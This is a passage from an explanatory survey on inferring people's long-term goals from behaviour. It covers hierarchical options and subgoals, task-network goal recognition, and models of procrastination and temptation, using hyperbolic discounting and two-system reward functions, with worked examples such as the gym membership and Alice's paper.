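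Their test on human behaviour used Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. The model assigned a reward of −1 to each click and +20 to reaching the target. It also included options for navigating to the pages that appeared most often in the training games, such as *United States* and *Europe*. Many players apparently head for a well-connected page first and then work towards the target, so a learner should not conclude from a visit to *United States* that the player is interested in the country.

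The model fitted the training data best with about 150 options. Without options, changing $\beta$ hardly affected the fit, so a better noise setting could not have produced the same improvement. The methods were tested on picking the player's real target over a random page the same number of clicks away, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy rose from 62% with ordinary Bayesian IRL to 66% with options. This was about as good as an earlier method based on the similarity of the articles' topics, but worse than the best method, which used hand-designed features. The model used the same options for every player, so the result gives little evidence about whether a learner could discover one individual's skills.

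### Why the number of option sequences explodes

A new option could start at any of the $T-1$ points between $T$ steps, so there are $2^{T-1}$ ways to divide the steps into options. For 20 steps, that is 524,288, and the number is larger if several options could explain the same stretch. Cundy and Filan give a similar count, in which there can be $n^m$ option sequences if options can reach each of $m$ landmarks from $n$ other states. Their procedure lists all of these sequences, so they expect it to become impractical on long records.

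The list is avoidable, at least when the options are known. In their model, the choice of an option depends only on the current state, so the learner doesn't need to remember how the person got there. Let $F_j$ be the total probability of all option sequences that explain the first $j$ steps and end there, with $F_0 = 1$. Then

$$F_j = \sum_{i<j} F_i \sum_{o} \pi(o \mid s_i)\,P(\text{option } o \text{ produces steps } i+1 \text{ to } j)$$

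For 20 steps, this requires only 210 start-end pairs, and the final value $F_{20}$ equals the sum over all the sequences.

No such trick removes the uncertainty about which options the person has. Even if every option is a fixed rule that assigns one of four directions to each of the taxi grid's 25 cells, there are $4^{25}$ (about $10^{15}$) possible options, and she could have any subset of them. The learner therefore needs a strong prior about which skills people acquire, such as Cundy and Filan's assumption that drivers learn routes to places near the landmarks.

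### Subgoals that belong to the task

In other hierarchical models, the person makes a detour because her task requires it. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, studied workers in a simulated warehouse who had to collect certain items and deliver them to a destination. Their model has the same three levels as the general one. The destination determines which lists of subgoals are possible, a variable tracks the current subgoal, and the worker moves towards it by the Boltzmann rule. When she reaches a subgoal, the variable moves to the next one on the list. The worker gets a reward of 100 at the destination once she has collected everything on the list, and she loses 2 for every step. She gets no reward for the items.

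In their experiment, 29 people watched eight deliveries for each of 22 jobs and worked out which item lists each job had. Workers could also pick up extra items that lay on their way, so carrying an item did not prove that it was on the list. The best evidence was a detour, since no worker would walk further for an item she didn't need. When every route was as short as possible, participants had to judge whether the workers kept passing an item by chance. If a third of the shortest routes pass an item, for example, the probability that eight routes chosen at random all pass it is 1 in 6,561.

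The model's inferences correlated with the participants' at 0.973. A version that analysed each delivery separately reached only 0.644, mainly because it inferred too many lists. The full model's prior favours reusing a list. After seven deliveries, it gives a new list a probability of only about 0.002 for the eighth, so the model needs strong evidence to add one. In one job, all eight workers went out of their way for item 5 and also picked up various other items. Participants and the full model both inferred that the list contained only item 5.

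This kind of learning requires several completed examples of the same task. The model also assigns zero probability to any completed delivery that misses a subgoal, so it cannot represent a worker who forgets an item. An observer of long-term plans often has only one unfinished example, and people frequently abandon subgoals.

Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, need less structure. They represent each subgoal as a place with a reward and let the data determine how many there are. Given the states, the joint probability of the actions $a$, the assignments $z$ and the subgoals $g_1, g_2, \dots$ is

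$$P(a, z, g \mid s) = P(z) \prod_{k} P(g_k \mid s) \prod_{d} P(a_d \mid s_d, g_{z_d})$$

where $z_d$ is the number of the subgoal behind the $d$-th observed action. They offer two versions of $P(z)$. In the spatial version, each state has one subgoal, so the person always pursues the same thing in the same place. The temporal version assigns subgoals to moments instead. It links moments together, with a preference for those close in time, and all linked moments share a subgoal. This makes it more likely that the person sticks with a subgoal for a while, and it prevents a single wrong turn from looking like a new plan.

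The temporal version is necessary if someone does different things in the same state. Šošić and colleagues point out that this happens either because the person's goal has changed or because the state description omits something that affects their choice. For example, if the student's record does not include whether the exam is over, a learning algorithm may wrongly infer that her goal changed in June.

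They also found a problem with the usual Boltzmann rule that matters for distant goals. Suppose a subgoal gives a single reward of 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 1. If the subgoal is two steps away, the rule gives a step towards it a probability of 0.82 and a step away 0.18. If it is twenty steps away, discounting shrinks the difference between the Q-values, and the probability of a step towards it falls to 0.56. Someone who steps in that direction therefore provides more evidence for the near subgoal than for the far one, although both predict the same step. To correct this, Šošić and colleagues rescale the Q-values in each state:

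$$Q^{\bullet}(s,a \mid g) = \frac{Q^*(s,a \mid g) - \min_{a'} Q^*(s,a' \mid g)}{\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a' \mid g) - \min_{a'} Q^*(s,a' \mid g)}$$

The best action now always has a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, so the distance to the subgoal matters much less. However, the rescaling discards some information. People tend to be more careful when more is at stake, but the new rule predicts the same error rate for trivial and important choices.

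The inferred subgoals are often vague. In one grid, a subgoal anywhere in three corridors explained the observed path equally well. An earlier version of the method was less vague because it considered only places the person had visited, but it would always be wrong about a subgoal she had yet to reach. The vaguer version is therefore better for inferring long-term goals.

Šošić and colleagues report that their method outperformed the alternatives even on simulated experts that had no real subgoals and whose rewards were spread over many states. This flexibility is useful for prediction, but it means accurate predictions are not evidence that a person has the inferred subgoals. Giving every state its own subgoal can reproduce any optimal policy exactly.

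### What a detour implies about values

The warehouse worker and the taxi driver both go out of their way, but for different reasons. The worker has to collect the item, so a more direct route that missed its shelf would not help her. The driver has no reason to visit her workplace and would be better off if someone showed her the direct route. Cundy and Filan make this distinction, describing Nakahashi and colleagues' hierarchy as inherent in the task and their own as a shortcut that the planner uses. This shortcut can lead to routes that are good given the planner's skills but worse than the best available.

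A single trip past the workplace fits both explanations, since the driver might have an errand there. Other situations separate them.

| Situation | The workplace is a shortcut in her planning | She has an errand there |
|---|---|---|
| The satnav shows a quicker direct route | She takes it | She still goes past the workplace |
| The office is shut but the road is open | She takes her usual route | She probably goes another way |
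| She is driving to other places nearby | She often passes the workplace | She passes it only if the errand is still to do |

The test in the last row is useful because it requires no intervention. People reuse skills for many goals, so a learner can look for the same sequence of actions on trips to different destinations. But a necessary daily errand would look similar, so the learner might then need one of the other tests.

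The same distinction applies to the student. If her degree requires a dull statistics course, the course is a subgoal of the task, and an assistant that helped her avoid it would harm her. If she copies out her notes by hand because she has always revised that way, the copying is an option, and a better method might save her hours. Neither taking the course nor copying the notes shows that she enjoys doing so.

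A learner can still make that mistake inside a hierarchical model. Šošić and colleagues' reward for reaching a subgoal helps predict the next few steps, as MacGlashan and Littman's short-horizon reward functions did, but it is not a measure of what the person values. Nakahashi and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the reward only at the destination, but their model must be given the possible destinations in advance.

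### Recognising goals from known methods

A learner can also start with a description of how people usually carry out a task. A hierarchical task network contains methods for splitting large tasks into smaller ones, down to single actions. For example, making soup might consist of picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, use such a network to calculate the probability of the observed actions $\hat{o}$ under each goal:

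$$P(\hat{o} \mid g, s_0) = \sum_{N,\ell} P(N \mid g)\,P(\ell \mid N, s_0)\,P(\hat{o} \mid \ell)$$

$P(N \mid g)$ is the probability that a person with goal $g$ would choose the methods that lead to the set of actions $N$, and methods that take less effort are more likely. $P(\ell \mid N, s_0)$ is the probability that she would carry out those actions in the order $\ell$ from the starting state $s_0$. $P(\hat{o} \mid \ell)$ allows for an unfinished plan and for actions that the observer missed.

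There are too many plans to add up, so for each goal Zhang and colleagues compare only the best plan that includes the observed actions and the best plan overall. In a simplified version, the probability of the observations is $e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the extra cost of the plan that fits them. Suppose the best plan for goal A has a cost of 4, but the best one that fits the observations has a cost of 6. The best plan for goal B has a cost of 7 and already fits them. An older method picks A because its fitting plan has the lowest cost. With equal priors, the simplified version gives B a probability of 0.88, because someone who wanted A would probably have acted differently.

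The cooking tasks used to test the method had more than 1,000 possible meals, many of which begin with the same actions. The table shows how often each method's best guess was right, and how often the true meal was among the five candidates the new method considered.

| Share of the actions seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage model | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Older method | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
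| True meal among the five candidates | 22.3% | 72.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The new method did better than the older one early on but worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later losses to the test data, which came from planners that always minimised cost, as the older method assumes. Real cooks are less consistent, so the new method might do better with them, but this has not been tested. The bottom row shows a bigger obstacle to early inference, which is that the true meal was usually not among the candidates after a fifth of the actions.

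Long-term plans are also hard to infer because most of what people do is unrelated to any one goal. The older method cannot handle unrelated actions. Zhang and colleagues took a record of someone cooking spaghetti carbonara and added one irrelevant action, putting milk in a second pan. The method inferred that she was also making vanilla pudding. When the added action was instead putting spaghetti in a third pan, the method found no explanation.

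Their own framework lets the person insert actions that are not part of the plan, each of which makes the goal less probable without ruling it out. They prove that this works if the planner can find every plan with such insertions, but they had no such planner, and the carbonara example shows only that the older method fails. A simpler approach in the general three-level model is to add a subgoal that covers everything unrelated to the goal, such as cooking dinner, and give it the same probability under every goal.

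### Learning the levels from labelled examples

A neural network can learn the connections between levels from examples if someone has labelled each level. In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior*, Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026) used four levels: actions, activities, low-level intentions such as getting dressed, and high-level intentions such as a morning routine. They combined a neural network with a table of which actions can belong to which intentions. The data were 15,002 artificial episodes, each made by joining about seven short recordings of a person performing an action. There were eight high-level intentions, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

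| Share of the episode seen | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, accuracy | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.4% |
| Sequence model without the hierarchy, accuracy | 68.1% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Simple classifier using only the action labels, macro-F1 | 67.7% | 76.6% | 82.1% |

The simple classifier scored slightly higher than the full system after a quarter of the episode and stayed within a point of it afterwards. The comparison is approximate because the classifier's score is a macro-F1, which averages precision and recall over the eight intentions. Another simple model, which counted the observed actions and ignored their order, reached 77.3% accuracy halfway through, practically the same as the full system. The hierarchy therefore contributed very little to inferring the goal, partly because of how the episodes were made, since shuffling their parts hardly changed how recognisable the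 intention was.

The hierarchy was more useful for predicting what the person would do next. For predictions three steps ahead, the system's top five predictions included the true action 64.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the sequence model. The table of intentions also prevented the system from predicting actions that were incompatible with its inferred goal. But the inferred goal could be wrong. In one example, the system mistook a morning routine for an office session and then predicted a consistent series of office activities.

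Soleimani and colleagues also tested episodes in which a low-level intention served a high-level one that it had never been paired with in training. Accuracy halfway through an episode fell from 77.5% to 53.9%. This is a serious weakness for inferring individual long-term goals, because people often use familiar subgoals for unfamiliar purposes. For example, a student may be learning Spanish to talk to a grandmother, but a system that has only seen people learn it for exams or jobs will probably infer one of those goals.

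### Choosing the number of levels

A designer can start with a flat model and add a level only when the data or the decision requires it. Errors that come in runs are one sign that a flat model is too simple. If the model assumes slips are independent but the person makes ten similar ones in a row and then none for a week, a persistent subgoal or an option is a likely cause.

The record also has to be long enough to cover several subgoals. If someone changes subgoal every four weeks, a month-long log contains about one subgoal, so most of what the model infers about her goal will come from its prior. A year-long log contains about 13, which is still few for learning how goals lead to subgoals. A table of the probability of each of 10 subgoals given each of 5 goals has 5 × 9 = 45 independent entries. The designer will usually have to estimate such a table from many people's records or take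 it from existing knowledge, as with a task network, and then check that it suits the person being modelled.

Two levels that change at nearly the same rate are hard to tell apart. If the fitted model implies that subgoals last three weeks and goals last four, merging the two levels is safer than giving them separate meanings.

The designer should then compare the models on complete episodes or people that were not used for fitting. Holding out random steps is too easy a test, because the steps on either side usually reveal the subgoal. The comparison should include a model that only counts actions, as in the comparison that showed how little the hierarchy added to Soleimani and colleagues' goal inference. It should also score goal inference separately from next-action prediction, because adding a level to the hierarchy can improve one without improving the other.

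A level may be worth keeping even if it barely improves prediction, as long as it changes what the system would do. The taxi driver's route is equally predictable whether she goes via her workplace as a shortcut or to run an errand there, but an assistant should suggest the direct road only if she means it as a shortcut. If the data fit both explanations, the model should keep both, and the assistant can mention the direct road without rerouting her.

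## Allowing for procrastination and temptation

Alice, the procrastinator with nine days to write a paper, is hard to understand because she cares about the paper but relaxes for eight days and writes it on the last. A longer record would not help a learner, because it already sees every day up to the deadline. Adding subgoals would not help either, because she has only one task.

### Alice's nine days

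Steinhardt and Evans modeled the case as a small decision problem. Writing the paper costs Alice 1 on the day she does it and later brings her a reward $R$, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The learner knows the cost and has to infer $R$. A rational Alice writes the paper on the first day if $R$ is clearly above 1 and never writes it if $R$ is below 1.

They compared two learners. The first assumed that Alice was rational apart from random slips, and inferred both $R$ and how often she slipped. After six idle days, it assigned a very high probability to $R$ being below 1. When she finally worked, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started. The second learner also allowed for Alice being a hyperbolic discounter, someone who weights a reward $d$ days away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ measures her impatience. This learner never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

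A simplified version shows why the two learners disagree. Let $k = 1$ and $R = 2.6$, let the reward arrive the day after she works, and ignore the small cost of delay. Seen from today, the options are worth

- $-1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30$ if she works today,
- $-1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37$ if she works tomorrow,
- $-1/3 + 2.6/4 = 0.32$ if she works in two days,
- $-1/4 + 2.6/5 = 0.27$ if she works in three days.

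She decides to work tomorrow. The same calculation gives the same answer each day until the ninth, when her only choices are 0.30 and nothing, and she works.

The table gives the probability of Alice's behaviour under four explanations, all of which use the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 50$ except the one in which she chooses at random.

| Explanation | Six idle days | Eight idle days | Eight idle days, then work |
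|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and doesn't care ($R = 0$) | 1.00 | 1.00 | practically 0 |
| Rational and cares ($R = 2.6$) | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Chooses at random, whatever $R$ is | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Discounts hyperbolically and cares ($R = 2.6$) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The second row halves each day because a rational Alice who cares loses almost nothing by waiting another day, so the Boltzmann rule makes working and waiting equally likely. If a learner considers only the first three explanations and starts with equal odds, after six days it assigns a 97% probability to her not caring. Her work on the ninth day then rules that explanation out. The remaining explanations are a rational Alice who made an unlikely series of choices and a random Alice whose choices contain no information about $R$. If waiting makes her noticeably worse off, the rational Alice becomes even less likely,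 and the learner favors the random explanation. Steinhardt and Evans's first learner did the same, which is why its estimate returned to the prior.

With the fourth explanation included, the learner assigns a probability of only 54% after six days that she doesn't care. By the end, it assigns a probability of 99% that she is a hyperbolic discounter who does care.

A learner still can't tell exactly how much Alice cares from her behavior over the nine days. In this version of the problem, she puts off writing the paper until the last day whenever $R$ is between $1+k$ and $1+2k$. That range is 2 to 3 if $k = 1$, but 4 to 7 if $k = 3$, so a learner that doesn't know how impatient she is can't tell a very impatient person with a lot at stake from a slightly impatient person with less. Some people who care also behave exactly like people who don't. If $k = 1$ and $R = 1.8$, Alice keeps planning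 to work a day or two later, finds on the ninth day that working is worth $-1 + 0.9 = -0.1$, and misses the deadline.

### Planning around a change of mind

Hyperbolic discounters change their minds as rewards get closer. With $k = 1$, someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only 55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because today the $110 is worth 3.44 to her and the $100 is worth 3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she switches to the $100. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because the ratio between the two weights stays the same as both dates approach.

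In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) cite a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind without such reversals. They illustrate the problem with a woman who can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she later enjoys the benefits. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefits 30 and going home 0. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+t)$.

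At the start, the full plan is worth

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

which beats going home. Once she has paid for the membership, exercising is worth

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1$$

and going home is now better. Nothing has happened to her rewards or her information. She is one step closer to the exercise, so it has its full weight, whereas the weight of the benefits has risen only from a third to a half.

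Her behavior depends on her discount function, whether she foresees the change of mind, and whether she can resist it. Skalse and Abate define three types of agent.

| Type | How she plans | What she does here |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it | Joins and exercises |
| Naïve | Makes the best plan afresh at each step and assumes she will keep to it | Joins, then goes home |
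| Sophisticated | Predicts what she will really do later and chooses the best action given that | Goes home without joining |

All three women have the same rewards and discount function, but an observer who assumes exponential discounting would infer the wrong rewards for two of them. The naïve woman pays for a membership she doesn't use, which an exponential discounter would do only if she enjoyed buying memberships. The observer would think the sophisticated woman has no interest in getting fit.

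When Alice submits depends on her type in the same way. With $k = 1$ and $R = 2.6$, the naïve Alice writes the paper on day nine. The resolute Alice decides on day one that tomorrow is best and writes it on day two. The sophisticated Alice works backwards. She knows that she would write the paper on day nine, and that on days seven and eight she would rather wait until then. On day six, waiting three days would be worth 0.27 and working immediately would be worth 0.30, so she would write it that day. The same reasoning applies three days earlier, so she writes the paper on day three.

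### Inferring the bias together with the preference

If a learner doesn't know which type it is observing, it can infer this along with the rewards. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a method for doing so. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, as seen from $d$ steps earlier, is

$$E_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[E_{d+1}(s',a')\right]$$

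where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action she expects to take there. The naïve agent expects to choose $a'$ as she would choose it today, at delay $d+1$. The sophisticated agent knows that when she gets there the delay will be 0, and uses that instead. Both then act by the Boltzmann rule. The learner puts a prior on the rewards, $k$, the reliability parameter, the agent's type and her beliefs about the world, and applies Bayes' rule to all of them at once.

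In one example, a woman walking to lunch through a small town takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A rational person who wanted a donut would have gone to another branch closer to where she started, and one who wanted the café would have kept walking. The model infers that she is either very erratic or naïve. If she is naïve, she must value the café more than the donut, because she set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the shop when she passed it. In a second example, the walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop, as a sophisticated agent would.

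Evans and colleagues then checked whether people draw the same conclusions. They told 120 participants that the walker knew the town well, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation in the first example and avoided it in the second. In another experiment, 71 participants saw one of the two walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They gave false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, such as the walker not knowing about the nearer branch or liking the second one better. The model ranked the same three explanations highest in each case. It gave temptation less weight because temptation fits these walks only for a narrow range of rewards.

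A third experiment is the most relevant to long-term goals. Fifty participants saw a woman make three lunch trips. She ended up at a donut shop twice and, by the longer route, at the café once. Counting her choices would suggest that she prefers donuts, but the model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and 54% of participants agreed. This supports the model only weakly, because the reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, which makes the result compatible with an even split. For 50 people giving one answer each, the usual margin would be closer to 14. The experiment shows that about half of people don't infer that she prefers what she chose most often. It can't show that they are right, because she is imaginary, and Evans and colleagues want future work to find a better standard than human judgement.

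### What unlimited data cannot settle

A learner can't always infer what would be best for a person in the long run, even with the right discount function, the right type, and enough observed behaviour to determine the probability of every action in every state. The table compares the woman at the gym with another woman who has different rewards. Both are naïve and use the weights $1/(1+t)$.

| | Wants to be fit | Likes joining |
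|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Reward for going home | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of joining, as she sees it at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of exercising, as she sees it once she has joined | −1 | −1 |
| Best course if later rewards have full weight | Join and exercise (total 13) | Join and go home (total 1) |

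With $\beta = 1$, each woman joins with probability 0.73 and, if she joins, exercises with probability 0.27. We can't tell them apart however long we watch them at this gym, even though a personal trainer would greatly help the first woman and be a nuisance to the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of a naïve or sophisticated Boltzmann agent determines her rewards only up to a counterpart of potential shaping, which has no simple formula and has to be worked out backwards from the final step. They also prove two theorems, under different conditions, showing that the remaining ambiguity matters when the inferred rewards are used with a different discount function, for example to advise a hyperbolic discounter as if she were patient.

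Their Theorem 8 covers any two discount functions that differ at some delay short enough to occur in the environment. For any such pair, there is at least one environment in which, whatever the true reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour as the true one under the first discount function and different behaviour under the second. The proof uses a fork where one branch ends at once and the other continues for many steps. Adding 10 to the reward for the short branch and 30 to the reward two steps into the long one doesn't change the choices of someone with the weights $1/(1+t)$, because both additions are worth 10 at the fork. For an exponential discounter with $\gamma = 0.9$, the second addition is worth 24.3, so the long branch becomes more attractive. Larger additions, or subtractions, can reverse the exponential discounter's best choice.

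Theorem 8 leaves open the possibility that such environments are rare. Theorem 9 applies to every environment with at least one non-terminal state that the person's actions make more or less likely, which includes nearly all environments, but it requires the two discount functions to differ over the first step. In the gym example, you can add any amount $x$ to the reward for buying the membership and subtract $2x$ from the reward for whatever she does next. Since her weight for the next step is 1/2, the two changes cancel and her behaviour stays the same. Under exponential discounting they leave $x - 2x\gamma$, which is zero only if $\gamma$ is 0.5. For any other $\gamma$, a large enough $x$ of the right sign changes the best policy.

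Behaviour produced under one discount function generally leaves the rewards too ambiguous to compute the right policy under another. But the theorems guarantee only that a misleading reward function exists, and a learner may not choose it. A prior that makes huge rewards unlikely, or an assumption that going home is always worth 0, excludes many of the candidate reward functions. The assumption about going home rules out the $x$ and $2x$ adjustment at the gym, but it does not separate the two women in the table, who both get 0 for going home. The theorems also assume one fixed environment, so observing the same person in a second one might help. They don't affect a system that only needs to predict a person's behaviour under her own discount function.

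The results are also limited to environments in which every course of events ends within a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, the hyperbolic weights $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ add up to infinity, and the value of a plan may be undefined. Theorems 8 and 9 include resolute agents, but Skalse and Abate don't exactly characterize the ambiguity for them, because a resolute agent may act differently in the same state at different times. They also don't address which of the three types is most like a human.

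### Two systems in one person

Another way to model temptation is to give a person two reward functions. Psychologists often distinguish a fast, automatic system 1 from a slower, deliberate system 2. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, assumes that system 1 suggests an action and that overriding it takes effort. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward functions of the two systems and $a^*$ is the action with the highest $r_1$, the person chooses the action that maximises

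$$r_2(a) - \psi\,\big(r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\big)$$

where $\psi$ measures how hard self-control is for her.

Someone on a diet can have a donut or a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. The donut needs no self-control, so its overall score is system 2's value, −1. The kale does need self-control, so it scores $1 - \psi$, where $\psi$ sets the penalty for self-control. She chooses kale if $\psi$ is below 2. If she orders today for tomorrow, each system discounts the snack by its own factor, $\gamma_1$ or $\gamma_2$, and she chooses kale if $\psi$ is below $2\gamma_2/\gamma_1$. With $\gamma_1 = 0.6$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.99$, that limit is 3.3. A person with $\psi = 3$ therefore eats the donut today but orders kale for tomorrow, the same kind of reversal that hyperbolic discounting produces.

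Peysakhovich extended the model to longer plans and simulated a person with $\psi = 5$ on a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie. She ate the donut when she started close to it, but when she started far enough away, she walked to the kale by an indirect route that avoided the donut. He recorded 50 walks from every starting point and gave them to an ordinary IRL algorithm, along with the correct discount factors. The algorithm inferred that she likes donuts, because nothing else in its model could explain why she ate them when they were near.

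A system that acts on this inference can make her worse off. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to put a donut on her desk. Without the donut, she gets 0. With it, she gets −5 if she refuses, because of the self-control required, and −1 if she eats it, so she eats it. Someone with $\psi = 0.5$ would refuse, but would still get −0.5. The offer harms both of them by system 2's rewards, but the first person accepts it every time, so an assistant that rates its offers by how often people accept them would rate this one as helpful to her.

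The corrected algorithm still uses the standard method of maximum likelihood, which looks for the rewards that make the observed actions most probable. But it computes those probabilities by working out what a person with two systems would do under each candidate pair of reward functions. There are two versions of the algorithm. System 1's suggestions take into account that system 2 will intervene again later in the version Peysakhovich calls sophisticated, but not in the naïve version.

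| Algorithm | Data from a naïve system 1 | Data from a sophisticated system 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | Wrong | Wrong |
| Assumes a naïve system 1 | Right | Wrong |
| Assumes a sophisticated system 1 | Right order of preferences | Right |

The sophisticated version is the safer choice on this evidence, but that evidence comes from a single simulated grid. The algorithm also had far more data than any real record would contain, including walks that started right beside the donut and others that started across the grid. The likelihood was very hard to maximise. Methods that improve a solution step by step found very poor ones, so Peysakhovich had to use a slower global search.

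### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a departure from rationality can make the inference easier if the learner knows what the departure is, although every departure discussed so far has made it harder. A biased person's mistakes can depend on what she wants, so they can help the learner distinguish between goals that would lead a rational person to act in the same way.

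Suppose the learner initially thinks $R$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5. A rational Alice's behaviour shows only whether $R$ is above or below 1. A naïve Alice with $k = 1$ writes it at once if $R$ is above 3, on the last day if $R$ is between 2 and 3, and never if $R$ is below 2. If the learner knows that $k$ is 1, watching the naïve Alice provides 1.52 bits of information about $R$ on average, more than twice the 0.72 bits from watching the rational Alice.

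Chan and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a driver in traffic with one of four reward functions. They varied how far ahead the driver planned and gave the learner the correct planning horizon each time.

| Driver's planning horizon | Information gained about her rewards | Similarity of a single best estimate to the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 |
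| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The learner could gain at most $\log 4$, or 1.386. The driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her rewards were, so the learner learned almost nothing from her. The short-sighted drivers also merged unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they tried to overtake by leaving the road. Chan and colleagues tested eight biases, including hyperbolic discounting, in small random environments. With enough data, seven of the biases had at least one setting at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

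One of the seven was the Boltzmann rule. If one action is better than another under every candidate reward function, a perfectly rational person always takes it, so her choice doesn't help identify which reward function is hers. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes takes the worse action, and how often she takes it shows how much worse it is. Part of the advantage over perfect rationality therefore comes from ordinary noise, which most IRL methods already assume.

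The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, the inferences were sometimes worse than the prior. Using the wrong model mattered much more than which bias people had. But an approximate model was often good enough. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength usually led to better inferences than assuming noise, as did confusing a short planning horizon with a low discount factor.

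These findings are compatible with the theorems of Skalse and Abate. Chan and colleagues looked for the true reward function among at most a few dozen candidates, and knowing the bias makes that easier. Skalse and Abate allowed every possible reward function, in which case no amount of behaviour is enough to identify the true one. A designer who can narrow down the candidates on other grounds therefore has good reason to model the bias. However, all the evidence that this works comes from simulated people, each with a single bias that the experimenters chose, whereas real people have several at once.

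### Bob's two sets of values

Steinhardt and Evans's long-term smoker, Bob, is a harder case than Alice. She eventually writes the paper, and that one day of work shows she cared about it. Bob never stops smoking, and we would expect nearly the same choices from him whether he values smoking or is only addicted.

In Peysakhovich's model, the two theories can predict exactly the same behaviour. In the sophisticated version, a person's behaviour maximises the value of $r_2$ plus $\psi$ times the value of $r_1$. If both systems discount at the same rate, only the sum $r_2 + \psi r_1$ affects what he does. With $\psi = 1$, the sum for a cigarette is 2 whether Bob's system 2 values it at 2 and his system 1 is indifferent, or his system 2 values it at −1 and his system 1 values it at 3. In both cases he makes the same choices with the same probabilities in every environment.

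If system 1 discounts more steeply, choices made in advance can distinguish the two Bobs. With daily discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the second Bob would turn down a cigarette offered for three days from now, because system 1's value of 3 would shrink to 0.65 while system 2's −1 would shrink only to −0.97. The first Bob would accept it. Paying for a treatment or asking a friend to hide the cigarettes would be similar evidence, but the Bob that Steinhardt and Evans describe does none of these things. Evans and colleagues mention a smoker who wants to quit and regrets every cigarette. An observer could use that regret as evidence, but Bob may not feel any.

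### Whose judgement counts

Even if a learner knew everything about Alice's or Bob's rewards and discounting, it would still have to decide which judgement to treat as the goal. The woman wants to exercise before she joins the gym, but wants to go home once she is inside. Peysakhovich points out that under hyperbolic discounting, whether something makes a person better off depends on which moment's preferences you use. In his own model, he avoids the question by assuming that system 2's rewards are the person's real ones.

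There is a good case for favouring the planner. People pay personal trainers to get them out of bed, which would be pointless if they fully endorsed what they do when the alarm goes off. The planner's judgement is also more stable. Skalse and Abate prove that if one policy has a higher total reward than another without any discounting, a hyperbolic discounter prefers it too when she chooses far enough in advance. A sufficiently patient exponential discounter also prefers it. So as people choose further in advance, their choices approach those they would make if every reward counted equally whenever it came. However, they may have to choose well in advance. With $k = 1$, the person choosing between $100 and $110 a day later prefers the larger sum only if the smaller one is more than nine days away.

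There are also reasons to give weight to the tempted person's preferences. She has to do the exercise, which the planner finds easy to recommend partly because he discounts it. When Alice schedules the paper for tomorrow, she counts only half of its tedium. The tempted person may also know things that the planner didn't, such as how tired she is. And if the pleasure of a donut is real, there is no obvious reason to leave $r_1$ out of her welfare altogether, yet a learner that always sides with system 2 would conclude that the best life contains no donuts.

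The planner's judgement is the better guide to a long-term goal, because a goal that a person drops whenever it becomes inconvenient and takes up again afterwards is still her goal. A system that learns from clicks tends to record the tempted person's choices as if they were all she wanted. But what the planner wants is not the same as what would be best for her overall. An assistant that plans for Alice should give full weight to the tedium she will have to endure on the day. Her planning self gives it too little weight, and so would a learner that copied her plans. Steinhardt and Evans mention a third possible guide, the choices people make after careful reflection, but turning this into a safe algorithm remains difficult.

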